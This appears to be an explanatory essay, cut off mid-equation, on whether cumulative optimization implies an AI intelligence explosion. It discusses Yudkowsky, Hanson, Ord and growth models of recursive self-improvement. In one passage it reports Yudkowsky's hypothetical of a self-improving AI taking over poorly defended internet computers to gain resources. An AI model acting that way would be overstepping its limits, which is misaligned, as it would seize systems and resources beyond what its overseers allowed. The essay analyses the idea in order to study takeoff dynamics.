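# Does cumulative optimization by minds imply an intelligence explosion?

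## What does it mean for optimization to accumulate?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems improve the abilities that let them improve further, so that their capability rises quickly by human standards. The mathematician I. J. Good named the idea in 1965. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and human intelligence would fall far behind. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out that Good only implied that the better machine must in turn design a better one, and so on.

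In a series of blog essays in 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI, argued that the history of life gives us reason to take an intelligence explosion seriously. Natural selection preserves useful genetic changes. Most animals learn quickly, but nearly everything they learn is lost when they die. Humans pass on what they learn, and their abilities have grown far faster than their genes have changed. Yudkowsky argued that the abilities of an AI able to redesign itself could grow faster still. His argument depends on a particular notion of optimization, and on the difference between optimization that builds on earlier results and optimization that starts from scratch each time.

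### Small targets in large spaces

Yudkowsky's *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* (2008) introduces optimization with the example of a car. If a car's parts, or its atoms, were jumbled at random, the result would almost certainly not be a car, or even a wheeled cart. Very few arrangements would serve a traveller as well as a working car does, yet carmakers produce one reliably. An optimization process is any process that reliably finds rare, highly ranked outcomes in a large space of possibilities. Human design and natural selection are both examples, although in natural selection nobody does the ranking; some organisms leave more copies of themselves than others do. Yudkowsky treats the label as an approximation, since neither people's choices nor natural selection produces a fully consistent ranking of outcomes.

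Optimization power is the size of the target turned into a number. The recipe in Yudkowsky's *Optimization* (2008) is to count the outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, divide by the number of all possible outcomes, and convert the fraction to bits:

bits = log₂ (all possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good)

Finding a design as good as the best 1 in 1,024 takes 10 bits of optimization, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰. Each extra bit halves the fraction of designs that are good enough, so the best 1 in 2,048 takes 11 bits and the best 1 in a million takes about 20.

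This measure is cruder than it looks because it depends on what one assumes would happen without any optimization, as *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) points out, and uses only the order of the outcomes. The second-best of eight outcomes scores 2 bits whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the other six. Going from 10 bits to 11 could therefore give a car a slightly smoother ride or an engine that starts, so a steady gain in bits need not be a steady gain in anything people care about.

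The formula also leaves out the time and resources that optimization uses. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected that if these are ignored, the "best" method is usually to try every possibility in turn. Yudkowsky suggested in the essay dividing optimization power by the resources used and calling the result intelligence. By that measure, evolution has great optimization power but little intelligence. It produced butterflies, which no engineer could build when Yudkowsky wrote, but it used a planet's worth of species to do so.

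Yudkowsky concedes in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) that for almost any real problem, nobody can calculate the bits. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he adds that the narrowness of the target corresponds poorly to most of what historians can observe, and that arguments about an explosion may do better with quantities people can measure. Bits are therefore useful for thinking clearly about search, but they don't give us data about the past.

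### What keeping the gains is worth

The biologist Richard Dawkins devised a toy problem that shows how much keeping partial results matters, and the High Altitude Observatory's *The power of Natural Selection* works through a version of it. The target is the sentence METHINKS IT IS A WEASEL, which has 23 symbols from an alphabet of 27 (the letters plus a blank). Random typing produces it with probability 1 in 27²³, so hitting it takes about 109 bits of optimization.

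The program starts with ten random sentences and picks the one with the most letters matching the target. It makes ten copies of that sentence, gives every letter in every copy a 1% chance of changing at random, picks the best copy, and repeats. In the example run, it reached the target after 1,240 rounds, or 12,400 sentences.

A program that types 12,400 sentences independently and keeps only the best would typically end up with about six letters in the right place. Blind search gains roughly one bit each time the number of tries doubles, so 12,400 tries gain 13 or 14 bits. The same number of tries gained 109 bits when each round started from the best result of the last. Optimization is cumulative when, as in that case, later rounds keep the gains of earlier ones and build on them.

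This works only if partial success counts and copying is accurate, two conditions that also matter in the history of brains and cultures. If the program gave credit only for the complete sentence, it could not rank one wrong sentence above another and would be back to blind search. With a 1% chance of change per letter, about four copies in five come through untouched, so the best sentence so far almost always survives. At 50%, copying would destroy progress faster than selection could make it. For knowledge, the share that reaches the next generation intact is called transmission fidelity.

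The example is unrealistic in that the program is given the final sentence in advance, while evolution has no such target. This difference affects where selection ends up, but the arithmetic of keeping gains is the same for any ranking that rewards small steps.

### A gene pool, a cat and a community

Yudkowsky estimates that natural selection needs hundreds of generations to do anything and millions of years to produce a complex new design. But once a useful gene has spread through a species, the next useful gene can build on it.

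A cat learns within days where the food is and which dog to avoid. This is within-lifetime learning, and it is far quicker than anything selection can do. When the cat dies, the information goes with it. Her kittens inherit the kind of brain that can learn such things, which is the gene pool's work, and then they start again. (This is a simplification, since some animals do learn from one another.)

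A human community also learns fast and keeps part of what it learns, first through speech and later through writing. This builds up knowledge, not brain tissue. Yudkowsky's *Surprised by Brains* (2008) imagines an argument between two observers who have never seen an intelligence before. The one who expects great things of humans says that ideas "will accumulate optimization, not the brains".

Suppose the gene pool gains 1 unit of useful design per generation and keeps all of it, while each cat learns 100 units in its life and passes on none. After 1,000 generations the gene pool has added 1,000 units, but the latest cat has still learned only 100, the same as the first. Now suppose a community learns 100 units per generation and passes on nine tenths of everything it knows. Its stock levels off near 1,000 units, where each generation forgets as much as it learns. If it passes on 99 percent,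 the limit rises to about 10,000. With perfect transmission there is no limit, and the community has 100,000 units after 1,000 generations.

So "humans accumulate and cats don't" is too coarse. How much leaks away can matter more than how quickly anyone learns.

Yudkowsky argues in his essays that humans are new both in accumulating optimization and in having general intelligence. A beaver builds dams and a bee builds hives, and neither could work out the other's craft, but a human engineer can study both. If human powers grew quickly, that may be partly due to the breadth of human thinking rather than to accumulation, and comparing humans with a cat isn't enough to separate the two effects.

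### What a neural network keeps

Present-day AI fits none of these cases neatly. A neural network is a program built from layers of simple connected nodes, and each connection has a strength, called a weight. In training, the network produces an output, and an algorithm measures how wrong it is and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the weights contain whatever the network has learned.

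The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers do this at scale. In pre-training, they feed the network billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, to produce a general "base model". In post-training, they adjust that model further, for instance by rewarding it for correct answers to mathematics problems.

Gains accumulate within a single training run because every adjustment starts from the weights that the previous one left. Whether they accumulate from one model to the next depends on the developer. A new base model usually starts from random weights rather than its predecessor's, but developers reuse data, some of which earlier models wrote, along with code and training methods. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) counts advances in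 all of these as "software" progress.

Developers can also keep the weights and continue training the same model. Chan and colleagues suggest this might avoid the wait for a new model, since a big training run can take three months or more, but they think it is unclear how far the method can go. A computer can copy weights exactly because they are numbers, so developers can choose whether to keep them, whereas a cat's brain is inevitably lost when the cat dies.

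### Faster, accelerating, explosive

People who reason from this history to AI often conflate three claims: that human capability grew faster than evolution, that this growth accelerated, and that similar growth in AI would be an intelligence explosion.

A process can be faster than evolution without ever speeding up. The community with perfect transmission gains the same 100 units in every generation, while the gene pool gains 1.

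"Accelerating" compares a process with its own past, so one has to specify what is getting faster. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, calls AI progress accelerating when each increment of capability, such as the step from the language model GPT-3 to GPT-4, takes less time than the one before. A commenter called this underspecified. I think the bigger gap is that it doesn't say what makes two increments equal. For example, a town of 1,000 people that doubles every ten years adds 1,000 people in its first decade and 2,000 in its second. Each extra thousand arrives sooner than the last, but every doubling takes the same ten years, as in any exponential growth. A stricter test is whether the doublings themselves get shorter, and "accelerating" will have that meaning from here on. Ord calls growth super-exponential when its doubling time shrinks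 towards zero. Growth equations are needed to work out whether accumulated improvements can produce such growth, since the verbal comparison with evolution doesn't settle it.

Growth counts as an intelligence explosion only if a system's own improvements drive it and it happens on a timescale that is short for the people living through it. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a general economic speedup. His example of a speedup is a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which computers run emulations of human brains and the world economy doubles within months. Nothing in that model is smarter than a human or designs anything smarter, so it doesn't describe an intelligence explosion. Acceleration alone isn't enough either. If a culture's doubling time shrank from 10,000 years to 8,000 and then to 6,000, its growth would be accelerating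 too slowly for anyone alive at the time to notice.

### Two meanings of "explosion"

The word "explosion" is ambiguous. Sometimes it means very fast growth. Chan and colleagues use it for AI progress that squeezes years of advances into months or less. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) consider technology as a whole and argue that AI could bring a century's worth of progress in under ten years. Yudkowsky's standard is also about speed, since it requires growth that seems fast relative to human experience. At other times the word means growth in which each doubling takes less time than the last, however long the first one takes.

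Growth can be very fast without its doubling time getting shorter, as it is in the nuclear chain reactions that supplied the explosion metaphor. Yudkowsky describes the first human-made critical nuclear reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The neutrons in the pile doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down. Most neutrons are released at once when an atom splits, but a small share come later, and the reaction could not have kept growing without them. If the prompt neutrons alone had multiplied by the same factor per round, they would have doubled every tenth of a second. Growth would have been more than a thousand times faster, but each doubling would still have taken as long as the last. A bomb multiplies its neutrons by a much larger factor per round, but that factor also stays roughly fixed until the material flies apart, so the growth is still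 exponential.

The same holds for AI. If automated research made progress twelve times faster and the pace then held steady, a year's advances at the old pace would arrive every month. That would count as an explosion for Chan and colleagues, but not for someone who defines an explosion by shortening doubling times. Evidence for one kind of explosion is therefore not necessarily evidence for the other. Below, "intelligence explosion" refers to the speed of progress unless shortening doubling times are explicitly mentioned.

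## How does the argument get from cumulative minds to an explosion?

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could outdo people at designing machines. In the passage that MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* quotes, he adds that the first such machine is "the last invention that man need ever make". (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is Yudkowsky's research organisation.)

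Good's argument doesn't establish how large the improvements would be or how long they would take. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10 points better on some scale, the successor designs one that is 5 points better still, the next gain is 2.5 points, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good expected, yet the total gain never reaches 20 points. Yudkowsky starts instead from the history of life, which offers at least some record of how improvement has gone so far.

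### The argument in order

Yudkowsky wrote *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* in June 2008, the day before a flight, and it reads that way. Put in order, it has six premises and a conclusion:

1. Natural selection keeps its gains but searches slowly.
2. Animal brains search quickly, but what they learn dies with them.
3. Language and writing let humans pass on their skills, which made the work of human brains cumulative.
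4. Humans then produced complex designs in far less time than natural selection needs.
5. The human brain, which did the designing, stayed essentially the same throughout.
6. An AI able to rewrite its own design would have no fixed part doing its searching.
7. So its growth over time would look unlike anything in Earth's history.

Yudkowsky's example for premise 4 is a programmer who designs a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in one afternoon, a task that would take natural selection millions of years.

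Premise 5 relies on Yudkowsky's distinction between a searcher and the things it finds. In biology, the searcher is the cycle of mutation, reproduction and selection, and it finds cats, butterflies and dinosaurs. A better cat doesn't change that cycle. In science, the searcher is the human brain, and it finds theories and machines. Yudkowsky calls the searcher a protected level when its discoveries don't change it. He compares this kind of search to jumping from island to island, where good islands tend to lie near better ones. The jumper reaches better and better islands, but reaching them doesn't change the jumper's legs.

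"Protected" refers to the brain's basic machinery, not to the connections that learning changes. People today have the same prefrontal cortex and cerebellum as the first farmers. The discoverer of Bayes's theorem, the mathematical rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, could not rewire his own brain to follow it. Yudkowsky thinks people underrate this machinery because they can't see it working. He points out that chimpanzees would gain little from being told to test their ideas by experiment.

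He illustrates premise 6 in another essay from the same year. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which the two of them argued about this, mostly in late 2008 ("foom" is their word for a sudden, very large gain in an AI's capability). In the essay's example, someone asks a capable AI to write a chess program. The AI uses its knowledge and ways of thinking to write the program, but is itself unchanged afterward. If it is asked instead for a better method of storing and retrieving memories, the result can change the AI, because it uses such a method itself. If it finds a better one, it can install it and approach the next problem with a better memory.

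Some things would stay fixed even then, such as the computer's basic instructions and the laws of physics. Yudkowsky answers that these don't do any of the searching.

### Two separate inferences

Premises 1 to 4 lead from accumulation to speed. A process that learns quickly and keeps what it learns should outpace natural selection, which is slow, and cats, which each start over. Premises 5 and 6 lead from the loss of the protected level to runaway growth, and the conclusion depends on this second inference.

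Accumulation supports only the claim about speed, as with the imaginary community that improved faster than the gene pool but at a constant pace. Runaway growth also requires each gain to make later gains come faster, and keeping the gains doesn't guarantee that. The two ideas are easy to confuse because both are about minds and both end in something fast.

The historical evidence is one-sided in the same way. Human history shows accumulation producing speed, but by Yudkowsky's own account (premise 5) it contains no case of a mind rewriting its basic machinery. Everything from the first crops to the computer came from brains that nobody had redesigned. History can therefore show how far accumulation goes without self-redesign, but we can only extrapolate what self-redesign would add. Yudkowsky put it roughly that way himself: if this is how things went without recursion, "just imagine what's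 going to happen when we add recursion."

### The Believer and the Skeptic

Yudkowsky wrote *Surprised by Brains* for the many people who find the extrapolation absurd on its face. In it, two observers, a Believer and a Skeptic, argue about what the newly arrived humans might do.

The Believer thinks that brains building on one another's work could design complex machines about a thousand times faster than natural selection does. The Skeptic had been thinking of a 50 percent advantage, in which case brains would need another eight billion years to catch up, and the Sun will have swollen by then. The Skeptic also objects that brains have existed for hundreds of millions of years without doing anything of the sort, and that a hand axe is much less impressive than a dividing cell. Nor does the Skeptic see how brains could make complex machinery when they can't carry out their designs through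 ribosomes, the molecular machines with which cells build proteins. The Believer replies that the brains will think of a way, and the Skeptic complains that this treats brains as magic.

Most of the Skeptic's facts are right and the Believer's explanations are vague, yet both are wrong by a huge margin. The Believer's boldest forecast is that after another billion years of evolution, brains might design a machine with a thousand parts in only ten years.

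The dialogue shows that a long and accurate record can be a poor guide to a new kind of process, because the record covers only the old kinds. It also shows that "nobody can say how they would do it" is weaker evidence than it sounds. But it doesn't show how likely an AI explosion is, because Yudkowsky picked a case whose ending he knew. If the Believer had made the same speeches about beavers, the Skeptic would have been right so far. One commenter under the essay made this objection, calling the essay a brilliant parable for possibility that has no bearing on probability. Another commenter said the analogy is mainly meant to counter "absurdity bias", the habit of dismissing a forecast because it sounds silly.

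Yudkowsky was similarly careful about his main argument. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* he calls it "mere analogic reasoning", good at best for qualitative predictions. He says that an AI rewriting its own code isn't really like Earth's history with a feedback loop added. He also admits that he chose his analogies using other beliefs, which he had not yet explained. Part of the case for his conclusion therefore lies outside the argument, and a reader who doesn't share those beliefs has less reason to accept the conclusion.

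### Slope, resources and efficiency

Yudkowsky's most useful tool for getting beyond the analogy is his breakdown of the speed of a search into three factors. He introduced it in *Life's Story Continues*, one of the essays that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint. The first factor is slope, meaning how many good improvements lie close to the current design and how good they are. The second is resources, such as the number of animals in a population or the computing power available to a program. The third is efficiency, meaning how much searching the process does with given resources. Efficiency depends on how the searcher is built, so a protected level is one whose efficiency stays constant.

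He uses "the speed of natural selection" to mean roughly the time a new adaptation takes to replace an old one after conditions change. Population size is a poor measure of this speed because a new kind of wolf that is 20 percent better at hunting but burns 10 percent more energy may replace the old kind and leave fewer wolves in the forest.

Yudkowsky's standard example of a change in efficiency is sex. Before sex evolved, organisms mutated and reproduced, and selection acted on the results. Sexual reproduction added the mixing of genes from two parents. Yudkowsky expects that this helped new adaptations replace old ones faster and increased the amount of genetic information a species can maintain against harmful mutations.

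Yudkowsky treats cells mainly as a change in slope. A cell wraps a set of chemicals in a boundary, so that a useful chemical benefits its own neighbours rather than whatever drifts past. This made specialisation advantageous and opened up many new designs. He says it is a matter of taste whether cells also changed the searcher. DNA is just as hard to classify, because it both opened up new designs and copied information more accurately, and Yudkowsky admits that his categories already overlap here.

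Science is knowledge about how to find things out, so it improves efficiency without changing the brain. The same brains make more discoveries in the same hours of work. Farming mostly added resources. It supported perhaps a hundred times as many people, and its surpluses fed specialists who could spend their lives on one subject. But more resources don't always bring a proportional gain in speed. For one kind of evolution, Yudkowsky guesses (he says he hasn't done the mathematics) that speed rises with the logarithm of the population, up to some maximum. If he is right, a population of a million would evolve only twice as fast as one of a thousand.

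If resources and efficiency never change but each discovery exposes more possible discoveries than it uses up, the slope rises as the search goes on, and progress can grow exponentially while the searcher stays the same. Yudkowsky says this explicitly and calls it acceleration, though exponential growth doesn't meet the stricter test of shortening doubling times. The slope can also fall if the search takes the easy discoveries first. Since either is possible, we can't infer from a past burst of progress that the searcher had improved, and Hanson doubted that history's largest speed-ups coincided with changes in the searcher.

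Yudkowsky argues that improvements to the searcher are so rare in biology because evolution lacks foresight. Natural selection can't adopt a change because it will speed up evolution a thousand generations later. The change also has to help its carriers within the next generation or two, or it dies out. A designer, by contrast, can aim for a better searcher directly. He thinks a creative biologist could name five good ways to improve evolution in about five minutes. If he is right, the rarity of such changes in biology isn't evidence that searchers are hard to improve.

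### When the searcher redesigns itself

An AI that rewrites its own design changes its efficiency directly, and it may also gain resources. In *Hard Takeoff*, also from 2008, Yudkowsky imagines an AI on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make the changes it already has in mind. It can make them much sooner if it takes over poorly defended computers on the internet or finds a legal way to rent a great many. An AI can't change the slope by rewriting itself, because the number of good improvements within reach is a fact about the possible designs, though a cleverer AI may get better at finding them.

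Yudkowsky uses a bond to explain the effect of feedback. If a bond pays $10 a year and its owner spends each payment, the total paid is $10 after one year, $20 after two and $30 after three. If the owner uses each payment to buy more bonds, those bonds pay interest too, and the total grows exponentially. Human designers improving a program are like the owner who spends the payments, because the work doesn't improve their own brains, while an AI improving itself is like the owner who reinvests them.

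Money reinvested in a bond at 2 percent takes about 35 years to double, and another 35 to double again. Feedback makes this growth exponential instead of linear, but it isn't fast by human standards, and the doubling time doesn't get shorter. The speed depends on the rate of return, and we can't infer that rate for an AI from the comparison with bonds.

Yudkowsky does not claim that every self-improvement loop explodes. An optimizing compiler translates code into a form the computer can run and makes the result faster. Applied to itself, it might gain 50 percent in speed once and then never improve again. Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, could revise some of its own rules of thumb. It made a few useful revisions and then stopped finding new ones. These programs were too weak to find more than a few improvements, which they soon used up.

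Yudkowsky predicts that a self-improving AI will either stall like this or shoot upward, much as the reaction in a nuclear pile dies down or grows depending on whether each neutron leads to fewer or more than one successor. He argues that the AI would progress at a pace people would find comfortable only under exactly the right law of diminishing returns, which he calls a keyhole. Human brains produced exponential or faster growth in technology without changing, so he thinks it would be odd if the growth kept the same shape once the brains themselves began to improve.

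This is the main argument for runaway growth, and it is more quantitative than it looks. When Hanson complained that Yudkowsky's abstractions had no clear connection to the historical record, Yudkowsky replied that the connection they need depends on how much weight one puts on them. Forecasting a doubling time requires a close fit to data, but answering an easy question, such as whether there should be rabbit fossils from before the Cambrian, doesn't. He included among the easy questions whether growth would pass through the keyhole between fizzling out and exploding. But the width of that keyhole depends on how quickly returns diminish, and Earth's history gives no direct measurement of that for a mind redesigning itself.

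Hanson objected more directly to premise 6. A system may be fully able to change its own design and still lack the wisdom to make useful changes. He thinks minds are like cities, which work well because people got many details right, and in which one bad change can upset ten things that worked. If he is right, an AI with full access to its own code might improve slowly for a long time.

Hanson also cites an attempt to build such a loop. In 1962 the computer scientist Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to make tools that would help people make better tools. His team built a working hypertext system, and in 1968 he showed a thousand professionals the computer mouse, video conferencing and linked documents. Engelbart was right about where computing was going and his team was many years ahead, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson thinks the effort failed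 because good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky thinks this loop leaves out the important part, because a mouse helps a person work but doesn't change the person's brain. He said he was shocked that Hanson would treat a mouse as comparable to a larger prefrontal cortex. His reply seems fair as far as premise 5 goes, since Engelbart's team never escaped the protected level. The case is still a warning, because the team had a feedback loop, talented people and the right ideas, but the loop's gains were too small to keep it going.

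### Does each improvement cost more than the last?

Yudkowsky says people often object that a steady series of improvements may require exponentially more work, so an AI would quickly reach an improvement it can't make.

How much this matters depends on how much each improvement helps, as well as how much work it takes. Suppose the first improvement takes two hours of work at the AI's original speed, and each later one takes twice as much work as the one before. The twentieth then takes about a million hours of work. If each improvement makes the AI 10 percent faster, it will be about six times its original speed by then, and the twentieth improvement will still take nearly twenty years. If each improvement doubles the AI's speed, the speedup offsets the extra work and every improvement takes two hours. Exponentially rising difficulty therefore prevents an explosion only if the work required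 grows faster than the AI's speed.

Yudkowsky argues from evolution that natural selection applied roughly constant optimization power to the line of apes that led to humans, and didn't need exponentially more time for each further improvement in their brains. In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, he goes further and concludes that the search for better brains met no diminishing returns at least up to the human level. If a blind process could keep improving brains at that rate, a mind that understands its own design ought to do at least as well.

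The answer depends heavily on whether selection was constant. Yudkowsky himself suggests that selection on the brain may have intensified over the last few million years, for instance because people preferred clever mates. If so, brains could have improved at a steady pace even though each improvement required more selection than the last. Interpreting the pace therefore requires knowing how strong selection was, which depends partly on evidence from fossils and genes.

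He also notes that fossils can't rule out the possibility that deliberate redesign might run into diminishing returns, even though blind evolution did not. The evolutionary record stops at the human brain, and an AI would have to keep improving itself beyond that point.

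## When does accumulated improvement speed itself up?

Whether improvement stalls or runs away depends on how much each gain helps with the next. Two equations show how sensitive the outcome is to this. One describes a community that forgets part of what it knows, and the other describes any system whose abilities help it improve.

### A leaky stock of knowledge

The imaginary community that passed on part of its knowledge follows a simple formula. K is what it knows, f is its transmission fidelity and c is what each generation adds:

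K(next) = fK + c

The stock stops growing at c/(1 − f). This ceiling is c at f = 0 (Yudkowsky's cat), 10c at 0.90, 20c at 0.95 and 100c at 0.99. Going from 90 to 95 percent fidelity therefore raises the ceiling as much as making everyone twice as inventive. At f = 1 the stock grows by c every generation.

These cases can look similar in a short record. A community that starts from nothing has 8.0c after ten generations if f is 0.95 and 10c if f is 1. But with f at 0.95 it will eventually level off at 20c, while with f at 1 it will keep growing indefinitely.

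Existing knowledge also helps people discover more. Arithmetic makes astronomy easier, for example. Suppose each unit of knowledge helps a generation create g further units:

K(next) = (f + g)K + c

Suppose a community forgets 5 percent of its knowledge per generation (f = 0.95). If g is 0.03, discoveries built on old knowledge replace three fifths of the loss, and the ceiling rises from 20c to 50c. If g is 0.06, they replace more than is lost, and the ceiling disappears. Growth then approaches 1 percent per generation, which doubles knowledge about every 70 generations, or every 1,750 years if a generation lasts 25 years. The dividing line is f + g = 1, so a community that forgets little needs only a small g to cross it.

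Even above that line, each doubling takes longer than the last. With g = 0.06 and an empty start, the stock takes 41 generations to go from 100c to 200c, another 51 to reach 400c and another 59 to reach 800c. The doubling time rises towards 70 generations because the constant contribution c makes up less and less of the growth.

Enquist, Ghirlanda and colleagues (2008) reached a similar result in *Why does human culture increase exponentially?*, which starts from the rising numbers of poems, musical works and scientific discoveries. In their models, transmission alone can't produce exponential growth. Existing culture also has to make people more creative, an effect represented here by g. They suggest that greater individual creativity may have come before copying, because a population of creative individuals might know enough to make copying worthwhile.

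Keeping f and g constant is a strong assumption, since people have to learn what is already known before they can add to it. In *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, the effort this learning takes eventually caps the stock of knowledge, even when accumulated knowledge makes both discovery and learning easier. Growth is exponential at first and then slows, forming an S-curve, because learning always takes some effort.

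Other assumptions lead to other patterns of growth. *Cultural evolution by capital accumulation* treats culture as anything that makes life easier and so gives people a head start. In its model, the stock of culture can go through phases of accelerating growth, and the same society can settle at either a low or a high stable level, depending on where it starts.

### The feedback exponent

In the leaky-stock model, each unit of knowledge gives the same help however much the community knows. A more flexible equation lets that help grow or shrink as the stock grows:

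dA/dt = aA^φ

Here A is capability, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and a sets the overall pace. The feedback exponent φ measures how strongly existing capability speeds up further gains. Doubling A multiplies the speed by 2^φ, but the next doubling requires twice the gain, so it takes 2^(1−φ) times as long as the last. The table shows the result with a = 1 and A starting at 1.

| φ | First doubling | Second | Third | Time to grow 1,024-fold |
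|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.66 | 62 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 6.9 |
| 1.5 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 1.94 |

At φ = 0.5 each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the one before, and at φ = 1 they all take the same time. At φ = 1.5 each takes only 0.71 times as long as the last, so the times (0.59 + 0.41 + 0.29 + …) add up to a finite total of 2. A therefore becomes infinite at t = 2, which is called divergence. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) proves more generally that A diverges if the speed of improvement always stays at or above a curve of this form with an exponent greater than 1.

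A community that forgets nothing but gets no help from its knowledge has φ = 0, while one with f + g above 1 approaches φ = 1. A process that keeps its gains can therefore level off, grow steadily or accelerate, and we can't tell which to expect just from knowing that it keeps them.

The speed depends on a as well as on the exponent. If the unit of time is a thousand years, the first doubling takes 586 years even when φ = 1.5.

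The value of φ also depends on the scale used to measure A. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating. An Elo rating is essentially the logarithm of a player's strength, where the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. The same progress is therefore linear in Elo (φ = 0) and exponential in strength (φ = 1), and neither scale is the correct one.

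Ord shows that the choice of measure matters less for divergence. If two measures always rise without limit together, then either both diverge or neither does. But some measures can reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. For example, a machine that stops making mistakes has an infinite average time between failures, even though its reliability has only reached 100 percent.

### How many improvements does each one trigger?

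In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky describes feedback using the factor k from nuclear physics. In a reactor, k is the average number of neutrons that one neutron leads to in the next round. For a self-improving system, k is the number of further improvements that each improvement triggers.

If k is 0.5, one improvement leads to a total of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, counting the original. For any k below 1, the total is 1/(1 − k), which is 10 at k = 0.9 and 100 at k = 0.99. The series of machines that gained 10 points, then 5, then 2.5 had k = 0.5, so their total gain never reached 20. The 50c ceiling comes from the same sum, with f + g = 0.98 in place of k.

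When k is above 1, each round brings more improvements than the last, and the total keeps growing for as long as k stays above 1. In Fermi's pile, a small difference in k determined whether the reaction would grow or die out. The neutrons released immediately gave the pile a k of only 0.9946, so on their own they would have produced about 185 neutrons for each initial one and then died out. The delayed neutrons raised k to 1.0006.

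At that value of k, the number of neutrons doubles after about 1,160 rounds. The delayed neutrons stretched the average round to about a tenth of a second, so each doubling took two minutes. The speed of growth therefore depends on both k and the length of a round.

The shape of growth also depends on how long each round of improvement takes, not only on k, the ratio of improvements in one round to those in the round before. Suppose k stays at 1.1, so that every round brings 10 percent more improvements than the last. If all rounds take the same time, growth is exponential, and the number of improvements per round doubles about every seven rounds. If each round takes 10 percent longer than the one before, perhaps because later improvements are harder to test, the extra improvements only offset the extra time, and progress is linear. If each round is 5 percent shorter than the one before,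 infinitely many rounds fit into twenty times the length of the first. A k above 1 therefore sustains growth, but the doubling time shrinks only if k rises or the rounds get shorter.

Yudkowsky uses k to sort opinions about AI. A k below 1 gives what he calls an "intelligence fizzle". A k slightly above 1 gives a "combustion", in which AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy. An "explosion" requires both a k well above 1 and short rounds, so the AI must be able to reinvest its gains quickly, for instance by rewriting its software, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

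The argument for a fizzle is that an AI may get only logarithmic returns on its work. If it puts in 1,000 units of work, it gains the natural logarithm of 1,000, or 6.908 units. Reinvesting those units raises the gain to only 6.915, so reinvestment achieves almost nothing. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *New report*, the post that announced the paper, objected to an early version of the formula because it was unclear what units the work was in. The choice of units changes the result, since 1,000 hours of work has a logarithm of 6.9 but the same work measured in minutes has a logarithm of 11.0. This kind of argument can't rule anything out without a measured relation between work and improvement.

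### Loop times and ceilings

A real system that diverged would pass every level of capability within a finite time. In the φ = 1.5 example, A passes a million at t = 1.998, and every later improvement would have to happen in the 0.002 units of time left before divergence. Real improvements require time, energy, computing hardware and data. If any of these grows too slowly to support the next doubling, the equation stops describing the system, even if it fitted well until then.

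In a famous example from 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a diverging curve to two thousand years of world population (described in Li, Gao and colleagues, *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, 2026). The curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026, but that date has passed without the population diverging.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects AI capability to become infinite. He lists ceilings that might stop growth: the limits of silicon chips, neural networks as a kind of program, the available training data, and the first AI's own ability to find improvements. Some may be far below the best possible intelligence. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* proves that divergence is impossible if limits on heat and communication keep resources growing more slowly than exponentially and if feedback eventually weakens enough. But a ceiling may be very high. A system that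 levels off after a millionfold gain has still followed the accelerating curve through about twenty doublings.

Ord's main addition is what he calls the generation time, which is how long it takes to get from a better AI to the still better AI it helps to build. The equation for φ ignores this delay, because it has every gain speed up the next one immediately. Suppose instead that each generation takes a year and adds A² to the current capability, A. Starting from 1, capability rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, more than three million. The doublings get much shorter, but capability is still finite after any number of years.

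For growth to diverge, the time each trip takes must shrink towards zero quickly enough. Yudkowsky describes a naive calculation in which computer speeds double every 18 months while humans do the research. Once the researchers run on the computers, the next doubling takes 18 months, the one after that 9, then 4.5, and so on, and the whole infinite series takes 36 months. He doesn't believe the numbers, but he thinks research would go much faster if researchers could speed up their own thinking.

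Li and colleagues reach the same conclusion as Ord with a different equation, in which an improvement helps research only after a fixed delay. Any delay, however short, removes the divergence to infinity, but it doesn't make growth manageable. With a three-month delay and illustrative values for the other quantities, the logarithm of capability eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that rate, a system that had improved a hundredfold would have improved ten-thousandfold in total 6.4 months later, and a hundred-million-fold after another 6.4 months.

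Ord thinks there is probably a minimum time for each improvement loop. Changing the software around a model can take seconds, but improving its main training takes months and a new generation of chipmaking equipment can take decades. The quick loops affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so he expects them to run out of improvements if nothing else changes. He therefore finds it plausible that growth would start at the human-driven exponential rate, accelerate while the loop gets shorter, settle into a much faster exponential, and finally level off.

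### Where the exponent comes from in AI research

Recent models of AI progress mostly begin with an equation that economists use for research in general. Progress depends on the number of researchers L and on the technology A that already exists:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

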